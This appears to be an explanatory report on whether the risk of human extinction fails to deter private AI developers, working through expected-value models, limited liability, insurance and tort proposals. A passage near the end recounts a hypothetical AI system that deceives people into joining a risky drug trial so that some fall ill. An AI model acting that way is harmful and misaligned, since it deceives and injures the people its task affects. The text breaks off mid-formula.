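# Does the prospect of total self-destruction make private developers more likely to build dangerous AI?

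## What is the fine print argument?

According to the fine print argument, a private developer can bet on a technology that might destroy the world much as if that outcome were impossible, because the developer will either profit or be dead. The "fine print" is an unwritten clause under which every penalty lapses if the product ends the world. Most dangers deter people because those responsible face consequences. When a chemical plant explodes, its owners lose the plant, face lawsuits and may go to prison. A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no victims to sue, no court to hear them and no owner to pay damages. In a bolder version of the argument, the danger makes the bet more attractive.

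In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, who run competing artificial intelligence (AI) developers, all called for a slowdown because they feared the current pace might lead to accidental human extinction, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. The same month, Soares asked in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* why the companies do not just stop if they are so worried. The economics writer Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, wondered why anyone would make something that they thought had a 25%, or even a 5%, chance of wiping out their own species.

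Both questions stem from the common intuition that nobody builds what will kill them. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said at a press event in Paris, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023). In 2026 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the related point that laboratories that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval.

Set out in steps, the fine print argument runs as follows.

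1. If the technology works, the developer that builds it gains a large private prize.
2. If the technology fails in the worst way, it kills everyone, the developer included.
3. After such a failure nobody remains to bear the loss, claim compensation or punish.
4. A loss that nobody remains to bear or enforce adds nothing to the costs that the developer weighs.
5. The developer builds whenever, by its own reckoning, the gains exceed the costs.
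6. Therefore the prospect of a catastrophe that nobody survives leaves the developer's incentive to build unchanged, or raises it.

Premise 4 is the easiest to doubt, because people care in advance about dying even though they won't be alive to regret it. The conclusion also joins two claims with "or", and the premises support "raises" much less than "unchanged".

A loan suggests how the prospect of total destruction could make developers more likely to build dangerous AI. The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about the end of the world, and remarked on Econlib (2017) that he could not collect his winnings if the world ended, whatever the cause. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan: if the world ends, does he have to pay back his mortgage? Suppose a borrower owes 100 and puts the chance of the world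 ending before the due date at 20%. The expected repayment is 80. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected repayment falls to 50, so more danger makes the debt cheaper. But this borrower does not cause the end of the world, and the calculation leaves out the borrower's own death.

### A small example and the notation

A payoff is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome is for the decision-maker. Expected value is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. Suppose a company with no rivals can build a powerful machine that has a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of killing everyone. The company gains 100 if the machine works, and the people who run it count everyone's death as a loss of 200 to themselves. Building has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70. Not building is worth 0, so the company builds the machine.

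If the same people count their own deaths as a loss of 2,000, the sum becomes 90 − 200 = −110 and they don't build the machine. LeCun's remark fits this company well, because it knows the danger, nobody else will build the machine, and its owners value their lives far above the prize. The break-even point is a loss of 900, nine times the prize, but it changes with the probability. Smith reports that Altman once put the risk of extinction at about 2% and that Amodei has spoken of a 25% chance of doom or of things going very badly. At 2%, a company without rivals would stop only if it counted the catastrophe as more than 49 times as bad as the prize is good. At 25%, the threshold falls to three times. So the intuition holds when the danger is close to certain, but at low probabilities it depends heavily on what the developer thinks the prize is worth.

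This sum leaves out everyone else's losses. If the rest of humanity would together count the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000,000, the machine imposes an expected loss of 100,000 on them, which the company doesn't count when it decides. Economists call a loss that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality.

Rivals complicate matters, and six quantities are enough to describe the choice.

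| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| W | Prize | What the developer gains if it builds first and no catastrophe follows |
| L | Loser's payoff | What the developer gets if a rival builds first and no catastrophe follows |
| D | Catastrophe loss | How large a loss the developer itself counts if the catastrophe happens, written as a positive number |
| p | Risk if it builds | Probability of catastrophe if the developer builds |
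| p0 | Risk if it stays out | Probability of catastrophe if the developer does not build |
| s | Chance of winning | Probability that the developer is first, given that it builds |

Building is worth (1 − p) × [sW + (1 − s)L] − pD. Staying out while a rival builds is worth (1 − p0)L − p0D. Subtracting one from the other and collecting terms shows that the developer does better by building when

(1 − p) × s × (W − L) > (p − p0) × (D + L).

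The left side is what the developer gains by entering the race, counted only in the cases where it survives. The right side is the risk the developer adds, p − p0, multiplied by everything it would lose in the catastrophe. For the company without rivals, s is 1, and both p0 and L are 0.

A rival can lead the company to build even if both companies count their own destruction as a loss of 2,000, which is enough to stop either from building alone. The risk is 10% whether one of them builds or both do, and a company that loses the race gets nothing. If the rival builds, staying out is worth −200, because the rival's machine may kill everyone anyway. Building as well, with an even chance of coming first, is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 − 200 = −155, which is better by 45. The same is true for the rival. Both companies building is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its choice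 alone. Both staying out is also an equilibrium, since a company that built alone would get −110 instead of 0. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

### Three readings

People who say that extinction does not deter developers may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

On the weak reading, danger deters a developer less than it should, because the developer counts only its own loss, D, and not everyone else's. It therefore accepts risks that humanity as a whole would refuse, though a higher p or D still makes it more cautious. In the example, the company that valued its own loss at 200 went ahead with a project whose expected loss to others was more than a thousand times its expected gain.

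On the middle reading, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. In the two-company example, if D rises from 2,000 to 20,000, building is worth −1,955 and staying out is worth −2,000, so the gap is still 45. Since p and p0 are equal, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero whatever D is. Tan (2025) makes this point with a formal model of a race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He argues against what he describes as a widely held intuition that a large enough disaster must restrain the racers. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same case about Washington and Beijing: both share the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, so each does best to ignore the risk.

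Danger raises the incentive to build only on the strong reading, which the inequality barely supports. A larger D favours building only if p is smaller than p0, meaning the developer believes the world is safer with it in the race than without it. A larger p, with everything else fixed, counts against building, even for a developer that sets D at zero and is indifferent to its own death, because it must survive to collect the prize. With no rivals and a prize of 100, such a developer values building at 90 when the risk is 10% and at only 50 when the risk is 50%. The strong reading therefore needs something more, such as a cost that the catastrophe would cancel, as it cancels the mortgage. Limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose only what they invested, is an obvious candidate.

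Tan defines a "suicide region" as the set of conditions under which rational players deploy a technology even though its expected value, after allowing for the risk, is negative. He finds that this region widens as D grows, because a worse catastrophe gives a negative expected value to more of the deployments that players would have made anyway. Their behaviour becomes more harmful, but they are no more inclined to deploy, so the result does not support the strong reading, though it is easy to mistake for it.

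### Informal versions of the argument

In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace briefly describes the weak reading. She thinks people with normal values, who dislike the idea of human extinction, might still knowingly deploy systems that threaten it if extinction is only a risk or is far off, so that they can still expect some benefit, if they don't value humanity's survival radically more than their other interests, and if the system benefits them materially.

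In one of her examples, a person must either deploy the largest AI model to date or try to call the project off. They believe models become an existential threat at some scale, but they give this model only a 1% chance of being the dangerous one. Calling off the project would badly damage their career, and they value the future of humanity a lot, but less than ten times as much as that career. The expected loss from deploying is therefore less than a tenth of the value of their career. They would lose more by calling the project off, so they deploy.

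The result depends heavily on the ten-to-one ratio. A parent who valued their children's survival as much as a thousand careers would call the project off at the same 1% risk. If Grace's character came to believe that the risk was 25%, the expected loss could reach two and a half careers, and they might well stop. Danger deters the person in this example too little, but more danger would deter them more.

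Grace adds that people who expect others to take the same risk see less point in abstaining. In the notation, p0 approaches p. She also notes that in many scenarios the catastrophe arrives decades after the decisions that led to it, so the people who made them have a long time to enjoy the proceeds.

A blunter version of the argument rests on that last thought. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes it in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They write that a cynic would call the builders rational, because if they hold back, somebody else will build it, and "they might as well get rich before they die." On this reasoning, if an OpenAI researcher who sees the danger resigns,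 OpenAI probably destroys the world anyway, and if OpenAI closed, Google would. A researcher who stays gets a salary of six or seven figures and perhaps a share of the winner's power. The salary matters to the argument because it arrives before the catastrophe, so the researcher keeps it in every case, whereas only survivors collect the prize W.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this is partly true but overstated. They note that inventors have often harmed themselves by mistake, without any calculation. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. They also think AI researchers have grown used to risks that other engineers would find monstrous. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while Amodei has put the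 chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. They also point to optimism about favourite solutions, and suspect that many executives who talk about extinction have never really pictured it. Finally, they suggest a selection effect, in which the people who took the threat most seriously did not found AI companies.

Much of this is conjecture about other people's minds, as the two authors acknowledge, although they say they spoke to many of the founders beforehand. If they are right, premise 5 fails. The developers underrate p or never feel its force, rather than having weighed the catastrophe and decided it gives them no reason to stop. On the psychological account, a developer that became fully convinced of the danger would probably stop, while on the cynical one it would carry on.

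Musk's behavior is difficult for the psychological account to explain. He had warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but he founded an AI company anyway. In June 2025 he explained that AI development would happen with or without him, and that he would rather take part than watch. He thought the result would most likely be good, but said that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats his remarks as evidence for the cynic's view, but not as typical of the people who run AI laboratories.

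## What does a developer lose if nobody survives?

Musk assumed that someone else would build the technology if he didn't. A developer with no rivals can't use that reason to justify building it. For that developer, not building is worth 0 and building is worth (1 − p)W − pD, so the decision depends on the prize W, the risk p that everyone dies, and how large a loss D the owners count if that happens.

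Suppose a developer's owners stand to win a prize of 100, with a 20% risk of failure. The chance of success adds 80 to the expected value of building. If failure would kill everyone and the owners count that as no loss, building is worth the full 80. If failure would instead be an ordinary accident, such as a factory fire followed by lawsuits, and they would lose 100, building is worth only 60. If failure would kill everyone and they count that as a loss of 500, building is worth −20 and they don't build. They break even if they count it as a loss of 400.

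The step from 60 to 80 illustrates the strong reading, because the owners have more reason to build a machine that might kill everyone than one that might burn down a factory. Replacing an ordinary failure that costs F with extinction changes the value of building by p × (F − D). This change is positive only if D is smaller than F, which means the owners would rather die along with everyone else than lose the factory and face the lawsuits. Very few people have that preference, and the legal cap on a company's losses doesn't protect the people who make its decisions from death.

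### Is extinction a loss of zero?

D measures how bad extinction looks to the developer at the time of the decision. The usual reason for setting it at zero is that nobody will be left to regret the decision, but the same reasoning would apply to a single person's death, and it would give nobody a reason to refuse a well-paid game of Russian roulette. People refuse because they weigh the possible outcomes before they choose. They also buy life insurance and write wills, which shows that they care about events they won't live to see.

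A developer's loss from dying can also be mistaken for zero because economists often set the value of being dead at zero. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, uses this convention. Jones explains that he could have chosen any number for death, but that once death is set at zero, life must have a positive value or nobody would prefer it.

The lone developer's calculation gives the same result on this scale. Suppose the owners' present lives are worth 500 and success would raise that to 600. Building is then worth 0.8 × 600 = 480, which is 20 less than they already have. Although death is scored as zero, the owners would still lose 500 by dying, and they would lose nothing only if their present lives were worth nothing.

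### Planning only for survival

A developer might accept all this and still argue that it should plan only for outcomes in which it survives, because no plan will have mattered if the world ends. If the developer survives, building is worth 100 and not building is worth 0, so this developer always builds.

Reasoning of this form is sometimes sound. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described a businessman who was thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman worked out that he would buy whether the Republican or the Democrat won, so he bought without waiting for the result. Savage called the rule behind this the sure-thing principle. A person who doesn't know whether an event will happen should choose an act that is better than the alternative if it happens and at least as good if it doesn't.

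The businessman can use the rule because buying a property doesn't change who wins the election. The rule fails for a driver deciding whether to overtake a lorry on a blind bend. If he dies in a crash, it won't matter whether he was running late, and if he doesn't, overtaking gets him home sooner. Overtaking looks at least as good either way, but it also makes a crash likely. The lone developer can't use the rule either, because building raises the risk from zero to 20%.

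Now suppose the machine is harmless, but an asteroid has a 20% chance of killing everyone next year. Building doesn't add to that risk, so D cancels out, as it did in the two-company example, and building is better by 80. This developer can ignore the asteroid when deciding whether to build, however much it fears death.

Most real cases would fall in between. If D is 500 and the risk is 10% without the machine and 20% with it, building is worth −20 and not building is worth −50. Building is better here, but it would be worse if D were above 800. Survivors-only reasoning is therefore valid only for the 10% risk that the developer can't affect, not for the 10% that building adds.

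### The value of one's own life

A developer who cares about nobody else still has their own life to lose. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Paradox of Doom* that a purely selfish person should treat extinction and their own death alike, because either one ends their life. The middle reading is therefore partly right, since once a catastrophe is large enough to kill a selfish developer, a few billion further deaths make no difference to them. But D then stays fixed at the value of the developer's life, which is far from zero.

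Economists estimate the value of a life from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. US government agencies use about $10 million per life when they assess safety rules. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, at that rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year of average US output per person. He values the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at about 180 times average annual consumption per person.

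Concern for family and other people adds to this loss. In principle, even slight concern for strangers should make D enormous. There are about eight billion strangers, so someone who counted a stranger's death as a millionth as bad as their own would add 8,000 times the value of their own life to D. But people's concern rarely grows in proportion to the number of deaths, and it didn't for the character in Grace's example.

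Jones uses the value of life to work out how much a selfish population should spend on making AI less dangerous. He treats the population as one representative person, who divides their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk about ten years away. The person should keep spending until another dollar buys no more in extra survival than it would in consumption. At that point, spending as a share of consumption equals the product of three numbers:

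- the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%;
- the risk itself;
- the value of the person's remaining life, in years of consumption.

With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the product is 1.8%.

Jones's fuller calculation gives much larger figures. In the main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's gross domestic product (GDP) would lower it to 0.75%. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

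Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk between 0 and 2% and drawing the other uncertain quantities from wide ranges. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or the money did little to reduce it. These figures exclude future generations. When Jones includes one future generation the size of the present population, optimal spending in the main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

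The exact percentages are very uncertain because nobody knows how much safety a trillion dollars would buy, but the direction of the result is more robust. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, and rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%. More danger gives selfish people more reason to protect themselves, which contradicts both the middle and the strong readings.

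But a company is a very small part of the population. At $100,000 each, about 340 million Americans would pay $34 trillion to avoid a 1% risk of death. A company of 5,000 people who counted only their own lives would pay $500 million. Jones notes that AI laboratories' actions impose huge costs on others, and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. His estimates therefore fit the weak reading well. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without special weight on the far future, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

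### How much risk is wealth worth?

A thousand times as much money doesn't make a life a thousand times better, so it would be a mistake to compare $10 million with the billions a founder hopes to earn and conclude that the founder should accept almost any risk. In Jones's 2023 paper, the value of a year of life rises as people become richer. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, which in his model also measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks.

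He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it. With the lowest risk aversion he considers, people should use it for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached about one in three. With a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, which economists consider ordinary, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they shouldn't use it at all in either case.

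With the higher coefficient, there is a limit to how much extra consumption can add to the value of life. In Jones's calibration, a year of an average American's life has a value of 6 on his scale, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Such a person should refuse any one-off risk of death above about 14%, even for unlimited wealth. Someone who already consumes ten times the average is at 6.9 and should refuse any risk above about 1.4%. On this account, a founder who is already rich would gain little from the gamble compared with what they could lose.

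Founders may not be like this. In slides for an August 2025 talk, Jones put the remark "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" next to the one-in-three result. He offered no evidence for it, but people who start companies have at least chosen an uncertain career. They may also want fame or power, which needn't lose their appeal as quickly as consumption does.

### People who expect to die anyway

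The limit on how much people benefit from extra wealth doesn't apply to a longer life. The same slides show that people with a risk aversion of 3, who would accept a risk of 2% or less for faster growth alone, would accept about 25% if AI also halved death rates. This is because they care about their total risk of death, whether from cancer or from AI.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong analogy because a person who declines to play stays safe, whereas everyone now alive will die of something anyway, usually within a few decades.

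In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average if nobody builds superintelligence. If somebody builds it and it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once therefore raises life expectancy whenever (1 − p) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any risk p below about 97%. In the notation used here, D is 40 years and W is 1,360, so even a developer that counts its own death in full stands to gain 34 times as much as it could lose.

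The 97% threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure and on valuing the last year as much as the first. If successful AI adds only 20 years, the threshold falls to one in three. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the middle of the rates Bostrom tries, his formulas put the threshold for the 1,400-year case at about 44%. He also doubts that people value extra years at a constant rate, since few would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years.

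A developer can also wait while safety research makes the technology less dangerous. Suppose research reduces the risk by 10% a year. Without discounting, Bostrom's formula implies that people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because after that more of them would die waiting than the extra safety would save. They should launch at once if the risk starts at 5%, wait about eight months if it starts at 20%, and wait a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. So the patient in Bostrom's analogy still puts off the operation for longer when it is more dangerous.

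Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, since they have fewer years to lose and can't wait as long. They may still value their remaining years highly. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. An old person may also want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but Bostrom expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, since young people may want an earlier launch for their parents and grandparents.

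Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, rejects Bostrom's conclusion. In *Full speed ahead*, he worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65, and he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom limits his calculation to people now alive, and he says in a preface to the online version that deciding what timing is best overall would require considering other important factors.

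That limit makes the calculation more useful for understanding a selfish developer than for deciding policy. Selfish people count the centuries they might gain but not the generations who would never be born. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) accordingly finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than humanity as a whole. A developer who badly wants to live may therefore be more willing to build. But the case for building weakens if the same benefits are available some other way. Houlden's extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which makes high risks harder to justify. Bostrom accepts that anti-ageing treatments from another source could considerably delay the best launch date.

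### When danger and prize grow together

In practice, the prize and the danger may both grow as AI becomes more capable, though the discussion so far has held the prize fixed. An AI that can do the work of millions of scientists could cure diseases and also design new ones. Jones's 2023 paper starts from the premise that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same circumstances where it could transform living standards.

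The lone developer in the earlier example counts extinction as a loss of 500 and turned down a prize of 100 at a risk of 20%. A more capable machine offers a prize of 300 at a risk of 30%. Building it is worth 0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 500 = 60, so the developer builds this machine even though it is more dangerous than the first.

The developer is responding to the prize, but an observer who saw only the risks and the decisions might take its choice as proof of the strong reading. With the same prize of 300 but a risk of 20%, building would be worth 140, more than twice its value at the higher risk. For risks and prizes close to the original machine's, each extra percentage point of risk lowers the value of building by 6, and the prize must grow by about 7.5 to make up for it.

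The same correlation affects how people respond to warnings. A developer or investor who hears that a system might be dangerous may infer that it is powerful and become keener to build it. Some critics dismiss such warnings as marketing for this reason. Such a warning then changes beliefs about both W and p, and either effect could be larger. Jones's ceiling also matters here, because if the prize is consumption alone and people are fairly risk averse, growing capability eventually adds danger without adding much to the prize.

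### Does the threat of extinction make people impatient?

Growiec and Prettner give a different reason to think that danger might weaken caution. People who may not live to enjoy a future benefit have a reason to prefer benefits now. In their model, a person faces a yearly risk m of dying individually and a yearly risk M of human extinction. A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − m)(1 − M), so both risks reduce that value in the same way.

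A person who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, in a population of constant size, discounts a future benefit only for M, the yearly chance of extinction, multiplying it by 1 − M for each year of delay. Their own death matters less because a descendant would enjoy the benefit in their place, but extinction would kill the descendants too. If M rises from 1% to 5%, the weight this person gives to a benefit thirty years away falls from 0.74 to 0.21. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction makes people less willing to invest in preventing it.

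This appears to contradict Jones, whose selfish population spends more as the risk rises. But Jones's population can buy a lower risk, whereas Growiec and Prettner calculate impatience for a risk that people take as given. They make an exception for measures that people believe will work, because someone who adopts such a measure can also lower their estimate of M. The exception fully covers the lone developer, which knows that by not building it can remove all the risk it would create.

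The result applies more strongly when the danger comes from something other than the developer's own AI. A developer that expects a war or a pandemic to end the world soon has less reason to spend ten years making its machine safer, since it may not last long enough to collect the prize. The researcher in the cynic's story, who wants to get rich before the end, reasons similarly. In both cases danger encourages haste, but it is a danger they don't expect to reduce.

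Ordinary impatience may matter more than the impatience added by the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner report that people's average discount rate in experiments is about 33% a year, though this estimate is very uncertain, while macroeconomists use rates of around 5% in their models. An extinction risk of 1% a year adds only about one percentage point to either rate.

Suppose the developer's profits arrive now and the catastrophe, if it comes, arrives in twenty years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss of 500 shrinks to about 188, and the machine's value to the developer rises from −20 to about 42. At 33%, the loss shrinks to less than 2 and the machine is worth nearly 80, almost as much as if the developer had counted extinction as no loss.

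## Does limited liability make a total catastrophe cheap for a firm?

So far this report has treated the developer as a handful of owners who could lose their own lives. A company can also lose money, but the law limits how much. When a company's product harms strangers, a court can order it to pay compensation, but the court can't collect more than the company has. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. Limited liability also protects the owners' houses and savings from the victims' claims.

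A company that causes harm pays for it only up to the value of its assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this limit changes behaviour, using the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear power plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the utility would lose only $100 million, so it may build a plant whose risks outweigh its benefits. Once it has built the plant, it may also spend too little on safety.

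Suppose a company with assets of 50 runs a 10% risk of causing 5,000 of harm, and could halve that risk by spending 3. This would reduce the victims' expected loss by 250. But it would reduce the company's own expected loss by only 5% of 50, or 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would spend. The company would pay for the measure only if it had more than 60 to lose. In Shavell's model, too, companies with more assets take more care, and those with very few take none.

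This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, the other main rule, a company that took proper care owes nothing. If the court would accept the safety measure as proper care, the company can spend 3 and avoid liability, or spend nothing and face an expected bill of 5, so it buys the measure. Shavell finds that a lack of assets reduces safety less under negligence. But a careful company pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may still build things it shouldn't.

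Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI, doubts in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence law will do much to restrain AI developers. After a road accident, he points out, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Someone injured by an AI system would likewise have to prove that the developer skipped a well-established precaution, and nobody yet knows which precautions make advanced AI safe. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability instead, as they do to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. That would make it much easier to sue, but the company still couldn't pay more than it has.

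### Why capped losses favour gambles

A cap on losses also affects which projects a company chooses. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, ask why nobody lends $100 million to a company whose owner has put in $10,000. Such an owner would favour projects with a small chance of an enormous payoff, because he would keep most of the gains and the lenders would bear most of the losses. Jensen and Meckling compare him to someone playing poker with borrowed money.

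The same thing happens when the losers are accident victims. Suppose the company with assets of 50 can either earn 20 for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of earning 150 and causing 200 of harm. The gamble loses 25 on average when the victims' losses are included. But the owners either gain 150 or lose the company's 50, so the gamble is worth 50 to them on average, and they prefer it to the safe 20. If the stakes rise to a gain of 250 or harm of 300, the average loss is still 25, but the value to the owners doubles to 100.

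As with the more capable machine, the owners are responding to the larger gain. If the gain stays at 150 and only the harm rises, from 200 to 300 or even to three million, the gamble is still worth 50 to them. Limited liability makes them ignore the extra harm but gives them no reason to want it, which fits the middle reading.

Lenders can protect themselves against a company's recklessness by refusing the loan, charging more interest or writing conditions into the contract, so the owners bear some of the cost in advance. But the strangers whom a dangerous product might kill have no contract with the company, so they can't charge it more for taking risks.

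### From bankruptcy to extinction

The financial columnist Levine (2025) writes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that nobody will pay if AI wipes out humanity. For the company with assets of 50, the possible disasters then look like this.

| Disaster | Company pays in court | Shareholders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of 40, which the company can afford | 40 | 40 |
| Harm of 5,000, which bankrupts it | 50 | 50 |
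| Extinction | 0 | 50, and their lives |

Shareholders care about what they have left, and extinction leaves them with nothing. So extinction isn't the cheapest disaster for them, even though the last row shows no legal bill.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the "disappearing defendant", whom the authorities never catch, from the judgment-proof defendant, who can't pay. Economists had used the two terms interchangeably. A hit-and-run driver who gets away keeps his money, so the accident costs him nothing. A developer that caused human extinction would also never face a court, but it wouldn't keep its money.

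Limited liability therefore supports the middle reading, at least financially. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, its owners lose no more of their investment if the disaster is a hundred times larger or kills everyone.

Limited liability makes the strong reading harder to defend. As in the factory example, extinction makes building more attractive only if the owners would lose more in an ordinary failure. Under limited liability they lose at most 50 in an ordinary failure and at least 50 in extinction, since they lose the company then too. If owners were personally liable for all the harm they did, an ordinary disaster could ruin them for life, and their loss would be closer to what they would lose in extinction.

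Many shareholders also own other assets. A pension fund with 1% of its money in an AI company loses that 1% if the company goes bankrupt, but it loses everything if the world ends.

So the strong reading requires a penalty that only extinction, and not bankruptcy, would cancel. Company debts don't qualify, because bankruptcy already releases the owners from them. The clearest example of a penalty that does qualify is prison. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people who have too few assets for a lawsuit to deter them. A director who faced prison after a disaster that killed a million people would not face it after one that killed everybody, because the director would be dead too. The threat of prison would therefore encourage a director to risk extinction only if they would rather die, along with everyone they know, than serve the sentence.

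### Which safety measures does a firm buy?

The cap also affects how a company divides its spending on safety. Suppose the company with assets of 50 can buy any of three measures for 1 each:

- A filter that lowers the chance of a harm of 40 by five percentage points saves the company 2.
- A security system that lowers the chance of a harm of 5,000 by one percentage point saves the company 0.5 and everyone else about 50.
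- Research that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves the company 0.5 and, if the rest of humanity counts its own end as a loss of 1,000,000, saves everyone else 10,000.

A company that considers only its finances buys the filter and nothing else, because it spends only on preventing harms that people can sue over and whose damages it could afford to pay.

The owners' fear of death changes this somewhat. If they count their own deaths as a loss of 200, the research reduces their expected loss by another 2, so they buy it as well. Fear of death gives them no similar reason to buy the security system. On this reasoning, a company may be most likely to neglect disasters that kill a great many people but leave its owners alive.

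The company also has no financial reason to make such a disaster smaller. If it reduced the harm from 5,000 to 500, it would still lose 50. In Weil's example, an AI system kills a million people and bankrupts its maker, which then "has no further reason to care" about additional harm. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Weil says that insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. Filan calculates that, at $10 million per life, this would cover 1,000 deaths but not 10,000.

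### Finding someone else to pay

A government can require dangerous companies to hold a minimum amount of money or to buy insurance. Few would buy enough insurance voluntarily. Shavell describes a party with $30,000 in assets that might do $100,000 of harm. If it bought full coverage, 70% of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

Compulsory insurance makes the company pay for the whole expected harm in advance, through its premium, so it has a reason to give up projects that aren't worth the risk. The insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful the company is and base the premium on that. Otherwise the company has already paid for its accidents and may take less care than before. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that requiring either insurance or a minimum level of assets may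 keep out some companies that have few assets but ought to be allowed to operate.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a leading AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't cover the damages, its competitors would have to pay the rest, with the riskier ones paying more. Friedman hopes that they would then watch one another and share safety tools. But each company might take less care if its rivals were going to pay. Friedman answers that the rivals should usually pay nothing until the company responsible has run out of money, and that companies already pass their unpaid damages on to the public.

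Friedman compares the sums involved to the cost of the Covid-19 pandemic, an estimated $16 trillion for the United States. In a discussion of Weil's *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a reader suggested holding programmers, operators and companies jointly liable. Weil replied that the largest harm anyone could pay for would then grow less than tenfold.

None of these measures covers extinction. An insurer could sell a policy against extinction for almost nothing, because it would never have to pay a claim.

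### Charging before the catastrophe

The remaining option is to charge the developer for the risk while someone can still collect the money. An example from Weil's interview gives an idea of the size of the charge. A developer has a 50% chance of making $100 billion, for an expected gain of $50 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. If the company is worth $500 billion, the risk of losing it in the catastrophe reduces that gain by only $500,000.

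If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. The bet is good for the developer, but it is bad for the world unless the developer's customers also gain a great deal. If the developer had to pay the $80 billion, it would decline the bet. A charge that rises with the risk would also give it a reason to make its system safer, since halving the risk would save it $40 billion.

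#### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil proposes collecting the money after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it tricks people into taking part. Some become ill and sue.

The court first awards the injured people compensation. It then asks what risk of an uninsurable catastrophe a reasonable developer would have seen when deciding to train or release the system. If that risk was a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the developer owes $80 billion in punitive damages on top of that compensation.

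The court divides this sum among the people the system harmed, using a formula from Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive damages are

expected uninsurable harm × plaintiff's share of the compensable harm × relative link to the catastrophe.

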